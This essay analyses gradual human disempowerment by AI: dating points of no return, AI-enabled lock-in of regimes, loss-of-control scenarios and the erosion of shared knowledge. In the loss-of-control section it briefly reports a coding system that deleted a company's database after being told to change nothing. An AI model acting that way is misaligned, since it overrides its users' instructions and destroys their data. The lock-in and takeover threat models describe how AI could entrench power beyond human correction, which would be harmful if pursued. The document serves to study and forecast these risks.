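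This works for planning a career, which can only start from the present, but it is a poor way to date a catastrophe. If "most" means half, country B in year 0 expects its point of no return halfway through year 12, when capacity will be 50. People who recalculate at that moment will place it more than six years later, when capacity will be 25. Until capacity reaches zero in year 25, every new calculation will put the point of no return in the future. To fix a date, a historian needs a fixed goal, such as preserving elected governments' power to change the pension rules, and a fixed list of means.

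The list should leave out actions that nobody knows how to carry out, such as writing the source code of a friendly AI. Another commenter pointed out that on the loosest reading of "could", there is practically no point of no return, because somebody could always type out that code.

Political will is harder to classify. Gabriel Alfour, who writes about preventing superintelligence, argues that a single G20 country could once have made a ban its priority, but that it is now almost inconceivable for one to lead by acting alone. If governments are merely unwilling, they may change their minds after an election or a frightening accident, and nothing has become irreversible. The case is different if the decline itself destroys their will, for example because voters now depend on the AI systems for income and companionship. It seems best to count reluctance as a lost means of recovery only when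 people can show how the decline causes it and why it would last.

### A range of dates

The point of no return is better stated as a range. Country B's government probably wouldn't know exactly how much capacity its reform needed. Suppose it thinks 30, 40 and 50 points are equally likely. The latest it could start a five-year reform would then be year 12.5, 10 or 7.5, respectively. If it starts by year 7.5, it is certain to succeed. If it starts after that but by year 10, its chance is two in three, and from then until year 12.5 it is one in three. The point of no return therefore depends on how much risk the government will accept, as it does for Aengenheyster and colleagues.

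This range, from year 7.5 to year 12.5, ends well before the severe loss in year 20. A historian who couldn't narrow it further could still say with confidence that the country was too late by year 13, and that the crisis of year 20 was a consequence. Heitzig and colleagues similarly expect the real boundaries between their regions to be "somewhat vague", but think the states on either side differ in kind.

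A range can also be too wide to give a useful date. If the reform might take from two to twelve years and need between 30 and 60 points, the last starting date could be halfway through year 15 or two years before the decline began. Even with well-understood physics, the climate dates for 2 °C run from 2022 to 2062 once all the policies and risk tolerances are included. The late end of that range does have a limit, because the fastest possible cut is to stop all fossil fuel emissions immediately. Estimates for human influence have no such limit, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure the capacity involved.

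Even a very wide range can guide a decision, because people who want to be fairly sure of avoiding the outcome should plan around its early end. Aengenheyster and colleagues expect that in practice people will only know in hindsight that they have crossed a climate threshold, and take this as a reason for more caution. For country B, caution means starting the reform in year 7, when capacity is 72, despite a one-in-three chance that the government could safely wait until year 12.

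## Permanence and lock-in

A country that has missed its last chance to prevent a severe loss may still recover from it. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would not call such a loss an existential catastrophe, because they measure losses against the whole future. Suppose humanity had another billion years ahead, and people everywhere lost all their influence for 200 of those years before regaining it. Those 200 years would be 0.00002% of that future. They would be terrible for the people who lived through them, but nearly all of the future's value could survive.

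If a catastrophe has to be permanent, nobody could be certain that one had occurred before the end of history, because past failures to recover do not rule out a later recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend that anyone who has measured a failure to recover by some date T should report exactly that. Anyone who calls the loss irreversible would also have to explain why the realistic ways of recovering will remain unavailable.

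### Impossible, too expensive or never chosen

Some harms, such as death, are physically impossible to reverse. Lost political influence could in principle be regained as long as people are alive, because somebody could train new officials and write new laws.

More often, recovery is possible but expensive. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, so the useful question is how much it would cost to undo a harm. People can restore some lost forests, for example, but at considerable expense. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* applies similar reasoning to governments. A government that has lost its experts on long-term risks could theoretically replace them, but this would take money away from urgent crises and AI systems for years, so a rational institution would not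 do it. In the paper's illustrative simulation, the decay of human capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with formal ways to contest AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems. The argument depends on incentives staying much the same, but a war or a scandal can quickly build support for spending that had looked irrational for decades.

A loss may also last because the people who could reverse it never choose to. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers this a central case of lock-in. If a dictator could free everyone but never will, the regime is locked in just as effectively as if the dictator lacked the power to free them.

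Ord says lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) avoids this definition because it requires deciding who is able to make a change, which is difficult if someone has designed the people or machines in charge not to want one. The paper instead defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards.

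This definition includes human extinction and any event after which everyone powerful holds values from a much narrower range than before. It allows society to keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its institutions might change beyond recognition, but which country dominated could still affect the future for a very long time. Lock-in can also be good, for instance if it protects basic human rights. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish between rashly imposing somebody's current opinions and the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

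### How AI could make an arrangement last

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would allow an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions:

1. The institution preserves its goal. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology, but a stored AI mind could answer such questions. Spare copies protect it from random damage. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%.
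2. It replaces the officials and soldiers who might disobey with AI systems that share its goal. These systems might drift as they learn, so the institution restarts an untouched copy to judge difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.
3. It prevents interference. If it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, it can store copies of itself everywhere and watch for rivals.

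The plan that Finnveden and colleagues describe assumes that AGI exists, that people have learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that one institution or alliance is dominant. They are least sure about the second assumption, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. But if nobody solves that problem and companies keep building stronger systems, they think AI systems with the wrong goals would probably end up in control, which would hardly return influence to people. They mainly argue that the plan would be feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to carry it out.

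MacAskill argues that something similar is fairly likely this century, and adds further mechanisms. Rulers might avoid death by copying their minds. With that technology in the 1950s, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government might design its citizens to approve of it, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, new technology would no longer threaten those in power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

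These predictions depend on AGI arriving, probably within decades, and causing an explosion of technological progress that concentrates power. MacAskill cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. The predictions also depend on the powerful wanting to entrench themselves. As evidence that they would, he cites a long history of purges, including the crusade that helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in medieval France.

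A regime would not need all this technology at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the danger to the regime falls. Suppose the regime has a 20% chance of losing power in the first period, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on. Its chance of surviving every period is then

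0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%

If the danger instead stays at 20% in each period, the regime has only an 11% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. Each period is twice as long as the last, so the risk per year keeps shrinking, but the regime will still almost certainly fall eventually.

### The record of past regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill's most durable example is the liberal values in the American constitution, which have survived in modified form for around 250 years. An institution needs a yearly failure risk of about one in ten million to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years. An institution that lasts 250 years on average has a yearly risk roughly 40,000 times higher.

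History offers no precedent for lock-in on this scale, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes fell because of foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, or rebellion, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

This reply works only if nearly all the causes disappear together. If a regime faces a 1% yearly risk from each of four independent causes, it will last about 25 years on average. Removing one cause extends that to about 33 years, and removing three extends it to 100. A dictator who didn't age, for example, could still be overthrown by the people around him. Finnveden and colleagues themselves cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing keeps the average dictator in power only four years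 longer.

The imaginary country A has no dictator and no AGI enforcing a constitution, and its ministries and firms keep replacing one AI system with another, so most of these mechanisms do not apply to it directly. But only people's lack of influence has to last in country A, and that could outlive any regime. Dynasties rose and fell throughout the Middle Ages while most peasants had no say in government. The short lives of past regimes are therefore weaker evidence against permanent disempowerment than against a permanent dictatorship. If ordinary people eventually gained influence because the powerful needed their work, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests, AI could also remove that need.

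### Two conditions for permanent disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki's test requires both the permanent loss of realistic means of recovery and the loss of meaningful influence. Country A loses its means of recovery in year 18, when its last capable officials retire. If a level of 0.3 marks the loss of meaningful influence, Country A loses that in year 26, the first year in which both conditions hold.

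Under the test, the catastrophe occurs at whichever loss comes later, so a country that had kept a reserve of trained officials would not have reached that point in year 26.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish H, the influence people have now, from Q, the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently, given the process under way. In year 18 without a reserve, H is 0.6 but Q is close to zero, while in year 26 with a reserve, H is below 0.3 but Q may be high. A survey of how government decisions are made might help estimate H, but estimating Q requires judging what means of recovery will exist later.

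People could disagree about which means count as "realistic." Recovering influence does not seem to require restoring the old arrangements. For example, citizens' assemblies with the power to overrule the agents could give people back their influence even if the old ministries never returned.

### Grades of lost control

A scheme with several grades avoids having to decide whether every loss is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sort events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

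- A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a threshold that the US government used for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
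- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

A government can prepare for a bounded loss of control without first settling whether civilisation would ever recover from it. The scheme distinguishes persistence from permanence because a harm can be interrupted without being reversed. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. Country A, for example, could stop handing over work in year 20 and still be unable to govern itself.

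Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Each of the 12 scenarios therefore has the same score on both scales, and the graph cannot show a harm that does little economic damage now but would be very hard to undo. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect measure. They leave human disempowerment out of the scheme because its nature is uncertain, although they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to identify. Country A's economy is growing, so it might have no damage to plot. To fit a slow loss of influence into the scheme, someone would have to measure severity by how much influence people have lost, and persistence by the time or cost needed to restore it.

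### Paying to keep a choice open

Sometimes it is worth paying to avoid an irreversible step before anyone knows whether it would do harm. The economist Claude Henry showed this in 1974, and Arrow and Fisher showed it independently the same year in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Arrow and Fisher consider a redwood forest that its owners could preserve or open to logging. If the owners log it now and later learn that it was precious, the knowledge is useless, but if they wait, they can still log it later. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called option value.

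Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a two-period example in which a project costs 1 unit and is equally likely to return 4 units or nothing. Suppose the project is to permanently close country A's training college for officials, and that it returns 4 units only if the AI agents prove reliable. The government will know whether they are by the second period, when a benefit is worth 0.9 times as much as the same benefit now.

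Close now: −1 + (½ × 4) + (½ × 0) = 1

Wait and learn: 0.9 × [½ × (4 − 1) + ½ × 0] = 1.35

Waiting is better for the government than closing the college at once, even though closing it now has a positive expected benefit, because waiting lets the government keep the college if the agents turn out to be unreliable. It should be willing to give up as much as 0.35 units for the delay. This assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If the factor were below two-thirds, closing the college immediately would be better.

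The benefit of waiting depends on learning whether the agents are reliable. If the government still didn't know this in the second period, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than closing the college now. The information is therefore worth 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45 units. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the auditors who could tell whether the agents were failing had already retired, Country A would lose most of this value and waste much of the money it spent keeping the college open.

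Sunstein points out that every option may involve irreversible losses. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if climate change turns out to be mild, and neither can the lives of patients who die while a hospital waits to adopt a better AI system. A government has to compare these losses, and calling only one of them irreversible would bias the comparison. Sunstein adds that people sometimes call a loss irreversible because what they lost was unique and differs in kind from any sum of money. Many people would describe self-government this way. That may be a good reason to pay more than the 0.35 units, but it does not determine how much more.

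### Replacing permanence with a probability

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, as Sunstein also observes, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working cannot get that time back. Yet no social order is strictly permanent. Even the most stable institution that Finnveden and colleagues can imagine might meet more powerful aliens, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. Even human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth for good. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years available.

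Sunstein answers the first difficulty by saying that environmentalists use "irreversible" to mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't need a special policy. People can avoid the second difficulty by stating the probability of recovery within a given time instead of claiming permanence. Finnveden and colleagues already define stability as a very high probability of lasting for a very long time, and they count as lock-in some outcomes that would end after millions of years.

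For country A, a severe loss might count as lasting if people have less than a 5% chance of recovering within 100 years. Recovery could mean keeping influence above 0.3 for at least twenty years, so that a brief uprising would not count. The table assumes that the chance of starting such a recovery is the same every year.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
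|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A society with a 0.01% yearly chance of recovering meets the 5% rule over a century but not over a thousand years. A century covers the remaining lives of nearly everyone now alive, so a loss that long would be effectively permanent to them. Someone who cares mainly about the next billion years would want a much longer period. Under either choice, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever falling, as in Greaves's escape-hatch case, would count as lasting even though it might not be permanent.

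People can also update a probability long before the end of history. Suppose historians initially think there is a 50% chance that nobody can ever overthrow a certain regime, and a 50% chance that it has a 5% risk of falling each year. If it is still in power after 50 years, the probability that it is unbreakable has risen to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^50) ≈ 93%

The chance that the regime will fall within the next century drops below 5% in year 58, when the historians could declare the loss lasting. If they had initially put the chance that the regime was unbreakable at 10%, they would have had to wait about a century. When they can declare the loss lasting therefore depends heavily on their first estimate. They would have to base that estimate on how the regime keeps power, including whether its AI systems obey its rulers as reliably as the rulers believe.

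## When the decline of shared knowledge becomes catastrophic

Every test for a slow catastrophe depends on people who can weigh evidence. Historians judging whether a regime is unbreakable, for example, need honest records and the skill to read them. A decline in epistemic health damages people's ability to weigh evidence, and can even look like an improvement.

Suppose that in year 5 the tax agents of the imaginary country A make 10,000 mistakes, and auditors find 80% of them. The official report lists 8,000. By year 15 the agents make 15,000 mistakes, but the best auditors have left and the rest find only 40%, so the report lists 6,000. The minister announces in good faith that mistakes have fallen by 25%, although they have risen by 50%.

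### Epistemic security

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to how people produce, share and assess reliable information. They worked through imagined crises in a series of workshops and identified four broad problems: hostile or careless people can interfere with public decisions more easily than before; people have more information than they can attend to; closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them; and new technology makes it harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

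A society can become insecure without getting any worse at maintaining shared knowledge. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR means global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to in order to handle the crises they face. The paper does not claim that the present situation is especially dire. For example, if a country's newspapers and universities remain as good as ever and its security stays at 60, but the level it needs rises from 40 by one point a year, the country falls short after year 20.

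A country might not find out that its shared knowledge has declined too far until a crisis arrives. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to pull money out of Metro Bank, a solvent British bank (Seger, 2026, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*). An episode like this shows only how well a country copes with a crisis of that size.

### Forgetting what is unusual

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a slower kind of damage called knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information people have and of what they think is worth looking for. A document preserved in an archive can still be lost in this sense if nobody thinks it is worth consulting.

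In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution whose tails represent rare knowledge. Each person can draw a sample from the whole distribution, draw a cheaper one from an AI that omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, or draw nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out what others neglect. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know.

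Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as other samples, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they were half price. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but then stabilized.

Peterson calls the distribution a metaphor, and the default AI is crude because it discards more than 40% of what there is to know. When the AI omitted only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the mean, the effect was minimal. The lesson about generations will probably hold up better, because people who never knew that something existed have no reason to look for it.

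### Ceasing to learn

People may also stop producing knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that good decisions combine general knowledge with knowledge of one's own case. Someone who works out a problem usually adds a little to both. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who fixes a rare bug and might post the solution on a public forum. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, the engineer learns less and has nothing to post.

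General knowledge also makes further learning more worthwhile. This can create a tipping point, a level at which a small further push moves a system into a different state that then sustains itself. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the model to roughly this:

next year's G = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge, δ is the share that goes out of date each year, e is people's effort, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds.

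Suppose a tenth of the stock of shared knowledge, G, goes out of date each year. People add 0.08 a year while G is at least 0.5, but only 0.02 once it is lower, so G can settle at either 0.8 or 0.2. If G starts at 0.8 and a better AI reduces the 0.08 to 0.045, G falls below 0.5 in year 19 and then sinks towards 0.2. Going back to the old AI in year 15 would let G recover towards 0.8, but year 25 would be too late, because people add only 0.02 a year with either AI once G is below 0.5. This is why the Stone Center describes a two-phase policy, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild the stock and then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

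That is a drastic response to an unconfirmed problem. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sharply people cut it. They also question the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. The Stone Center accepts that AI discoveries would make a collapse less likely, but expects public knowledge to erode anyway unless the effect of those discoveries is very strong.

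The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped reasoning things out, or they may be doing it in private chats and company wikis, but in both cases the public can read less of their reasoning.

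### Learning from people who learn from the machine

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that AI could fix a false belief in place by repeating people's own opinions back to them. This is a lock-in of beliefs, which needs no regime to enforce it. It would work like this:

1. A person leans slightly towards an answer, and the AI learns this from the person's messages or ratings.
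2. The AI gives the answer back, and the person takes it as independent confirmation.
3. The person becomes more confident, and the AI learns from the greater confidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI advises N − 1 people who do not talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

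(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach the truth otherwise. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81 and they get it right. At 0.11 it is 1.21 and they get it wrong. Yet everyone in the model keeps making fresh observations, whose plain average would lead to the truth. They have the evidence they need and give it too little weight.

Qiu and colleagues warn that the condition does not automatically hold in very large groups, because people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. Fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people also make the condition less likely to hold.

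They then used a small language model to simulate both 100 people and an "authority" they consulted, which had access to everyone's opinions. On four political and social questions from Reddit, opinions converged near one extreme or the other. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the questions were largely matters of opinion, so the result shows conformity more clearly than error.

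The real-world test used about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' moral, political and religious concepts were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. At all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend bent downwards. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues are not sure what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. A loss of variety isn't always bad, since it also happens when everyone abandons a mistake.

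### What experiments show about skill and variety

The evidence on individual skill is stronger. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), three randomised experiments with 1,222 people tested what happens when people lose access to an AI assistant. In the first, some participants had GPT-5's help with twelve fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the next three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

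The researchers' method of excluding weak participants may have caused part of that gap, so they corrected it in a second experiment. The gap shrank, with people who had AI scoring 71% and people without it scoring 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between these two groups may have other causes. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about effects over a whole career. Still, it seems plausible that the effect of AI depends on whether people keep doing the hard part themselves.

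Evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is mixed. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small but statistically significant effect. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that contestants' approaches had converged. Counting similar phrases could therefore produce a false alarm about ideas converging.

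### A majority that suddenly goes wrong

A gradual decline in individual judgement can have an abrupt effect on a group. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basis for this result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose n people, an odd number, vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

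P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

| Each voter is right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 51% of the time | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% of the time | 42% | 26% | 2% |

When 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, each voter's chance of being right can fall from 60% to 51% and the majority will still nearly always be right. A further fall to 49% makes the majority nearly always wrong. Someone who judged the electorate by its decisions would see almost no decline until individual accuracy was already close to 50%.

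Real electorates have no such sharp threshold. Some questions are harder than others, and people who are usually right can be mostly wrong when the evidence misleads them. Voters also share evidence and ways of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, so their errors aren't independent even if they never speak to one another. And many political choices have no correct answer.

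### One adviser for everyone

A shared AI adviser would make errors much less independent. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgement, which is right with probability p. If the leader is an AI and it is wrong, a voter is right only with probability (1 − π)p. When p is 60%, this falls below 50% once π exceeds one in six, and a large electorate will then usually repeat the AI's mistakes. Karge's general limit on an opinion leader's influence gives the same threshold.

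The next table assumes 101 voters who are right 60% of the time on their own and an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| Chance that a voter follows the AI | Accuracy of each voter | Majority accuracy when the AI is wrong | Majority accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 79% | 98% |
| 20% | 66% | 34% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | Nearly 0% | 90% |

Each voter becomes more accurate while the majority becomes less accurate, so a survey of individual voters would show steady improvement. The dependence between votes might not look alarming either. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². At the one-in-six limit, that is less than 0.03, which most people would dismiss as negligible.

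An AI that was right 99% of the time would beat the independent majority, so relying on it could be sensible. But mistakes made by voters who rely on the AI would be harder to undo. Independent voters who reconsider a question from scratch will probably reverse a wrong decision, while voters who ask the same AI again may well get the same wrong answer.

Asking several AI systems helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80% of the time. With the range of correlations measured between openly available models from different families, the majority of even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 4–18% of the time, whereas a majority of independent agents would almost never be wrong. Users cannot detect shared errors from the answers,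 because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

### Three places to draw the line

One possible threshold is the point at which people make errors faster than they correct them. If a country adds 15,000 errors a year to its records and fixes 12,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a year. Nobody can directly count the errors that everybody misses, but Country A could estimate them by adding 200 deliberately false tax returns to the auditors' work. If the auditors catch 80, they are finding about 40% of errors, and the 6,000 in the official report suggest a true total of about 15,000. The method fails for kinds of error that nobody thinks to plant. A country can respond to a growing backlog by hiring more auditors, so the backlog becomes catastrophic only if the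 country can no longer train any.

A second threshold is the loss of the last source that people could use to check the AI systems. Counting sources won't reveal this loss, because a source that looks independent may repeat a model's output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article by hand. The choice of films still comes from the model, but software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article.

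Too little disagreement is a better warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that in a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions. If a real panel of that accuracy has two or more dissenters much less often, and easy questions or differences in skill don't explain it, its members probably make the same errors.

The third candidate is the point at which citizens can't agree on what counts as evidence. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that the tax agents are failing, and auditors report that they are. One person thinks this report is four times as likely if the agents are failing. The other thinks the auditors are corrupt and four times as likely to write such a report if the agents work well. The first person's estimate rises to 80% and the second's falls to 20%. A second such report moves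 them to 94% and 6%. More evidence of this kind makes the dispute worse, and the country can't agree on a remedy even though both citizens are reasoning correctly from what they believe.

It seems best to date the catastrophe to when people have lost independent checks and have no realistic way to rebuild them. A backlog can shrink again, and a scandal or a change of government may restore trust in auditors. But without any independent check, people can't tell whether the backlog is growing or whether the auditors deserve trust. For country A, this suggests year 18, when the last person who could check a tax return by hand retires, if most other fields have also lost their independent checks by then.

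### The sceptical case

People have long worried that new media would damage what people know and how they think. Peterson mentions Plato's *Phaedrus*, which discusses whether reading harms memory and wisdom, and the twelfth-century scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that books had led scholars to stop memorising and comparing texts, so that errors spread. After the Second World War, critics feared that a handful of television channels would make everyone think alike. Later, people feared that social media would confine users to echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion about this. Scholarship continued after books became common, and it is hard to argue that people would know more without them.

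People today also have far better access to good information than their ancestors did. The International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that, in that respect, the world is more epistemically secure than ever.

AI can also improve people's work. Kallel and El Louadi cite field research in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained the most. In another study they cite, professionals using AI wrote faster and better. If people spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, general knowledge could grow. But these studies measured people's output while they had the AI, and Liu and colleagues found losses only after taking it away.

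The history gives strong reason to doubt confident predictions of collapse, but it is weaker evidence that AI is safe. Unlike a printed book, an AI system can learn from its readers and repeat their opinions back to them with more confidence. A suspicious reader could also compare a book with another copy. Knowledge does sometimes disappear, and Peterson's examples include the Roman recipe for concrete, whose durability later builders could not reproduce. Such losses were usually limited to one region or craft, while people in other places and fields kept what they knew. A few AI systems that advised the whole world would weaken that protection.

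Country A doesn't have to settle this argument before deciding whether to keep some auditors checking returns by hand. If the sceptics are right, those auditors will nearly always agree with the machine, and their salaries will be wasted. But they may be the only people who can tell the country if the sceptics are wrong.

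## Drawing a line through small steps

If the imaginary country A decides to keep some auditors, it has to decide how many. Losing one more never seems to turn a country that can check its tax system into one that can't, so the country could apparently let them all go. This is a sorites argument, which concludes that since no single small step makes the difference, no number of steps can. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one more never seems to make a heap, so a million grains apparently aren't a heap either.

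### One more transfer

Suppose an agency in country A makes 1,000 kinds of decision and hands one of them to AI each week, which takes a little over 19 years. The staff who made each decision leave when the AI takes over, so nobody can easily take the work back. Let G(n) mean that people still govern the agency after n transfers. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. G(0)
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if G(n), then G(n + 1)
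3. Therefore, G(1,000)

People clearly govern the agency at the start. The second premise is tempting because it is hard to believe that people could lose control of an agency in the week a machine took over ordering the stationery. But the two premises together imply that people still govern an agency in which they decide nothing.

The same reasoning works backwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out for heaps. People don't govern the agency after 1,000 transfers, and one transfer fewer would hardly put them back in charge, so they don't govern it after 999. Repeating this step implies that they didn't govern it even before the first transfer. An enthusiast for AI and an opponent could use the same kind of argument to reach opposite conclusions.

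Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, considers responses to such arguments. Some philosophers accept the strange conclusion, as Peter Unger did when he argued that there are no heaps. Others deny that logic applies to vague words. But the argument uses only two rules of logic. The first is that whatever is true of every n is true of each one, and the second is that "if P, then Q" together with P gives Q. Giving up either rule would undermine a great deal of ordinary reasoning. Gunnemyr concludes that the second premise is most likely the false one. If so, it is false that every transfer leaves people in charge if they were in charge before it. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for any particular transfer.

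### What someone could truthfully declare

Timothy Williamson and other defenders of the epistemic theory believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, one particular transfer, perhaps the 614th, ended human government of the agency. People's use of the word "govern" fixes the line, but nobody can know all of that use or exactly how it fixes the line.

Knowing that people still govern the agency requires a margin for error, because a correct judgment too close to the line would be luck. Suppose the margin is 50 transfers. After the 563rd transfer and until the 664th, nobody can know whether people still govern. An official who waits to know before declaring a catastrophe will therefore be almost a year late. Even supporters of this theory admit that it is hard to believe, since it is unclear how people's use of a word could put the line at the 614th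 transfer rather than the 615th.

Supervaluationists think instead that nobody has settled exactly what "govern" means. There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the acceptable lines run from the 400th transfer to the 800th. Then it is true that people still govern after 300 transfers, false after 900, and neither after 600. Every acceptable line puts the end of human government at some transfer, so it is true that some transfer ended it. Yet it is not true of any particular transfer that it ended human government, which many people find as odd as a hidden line.

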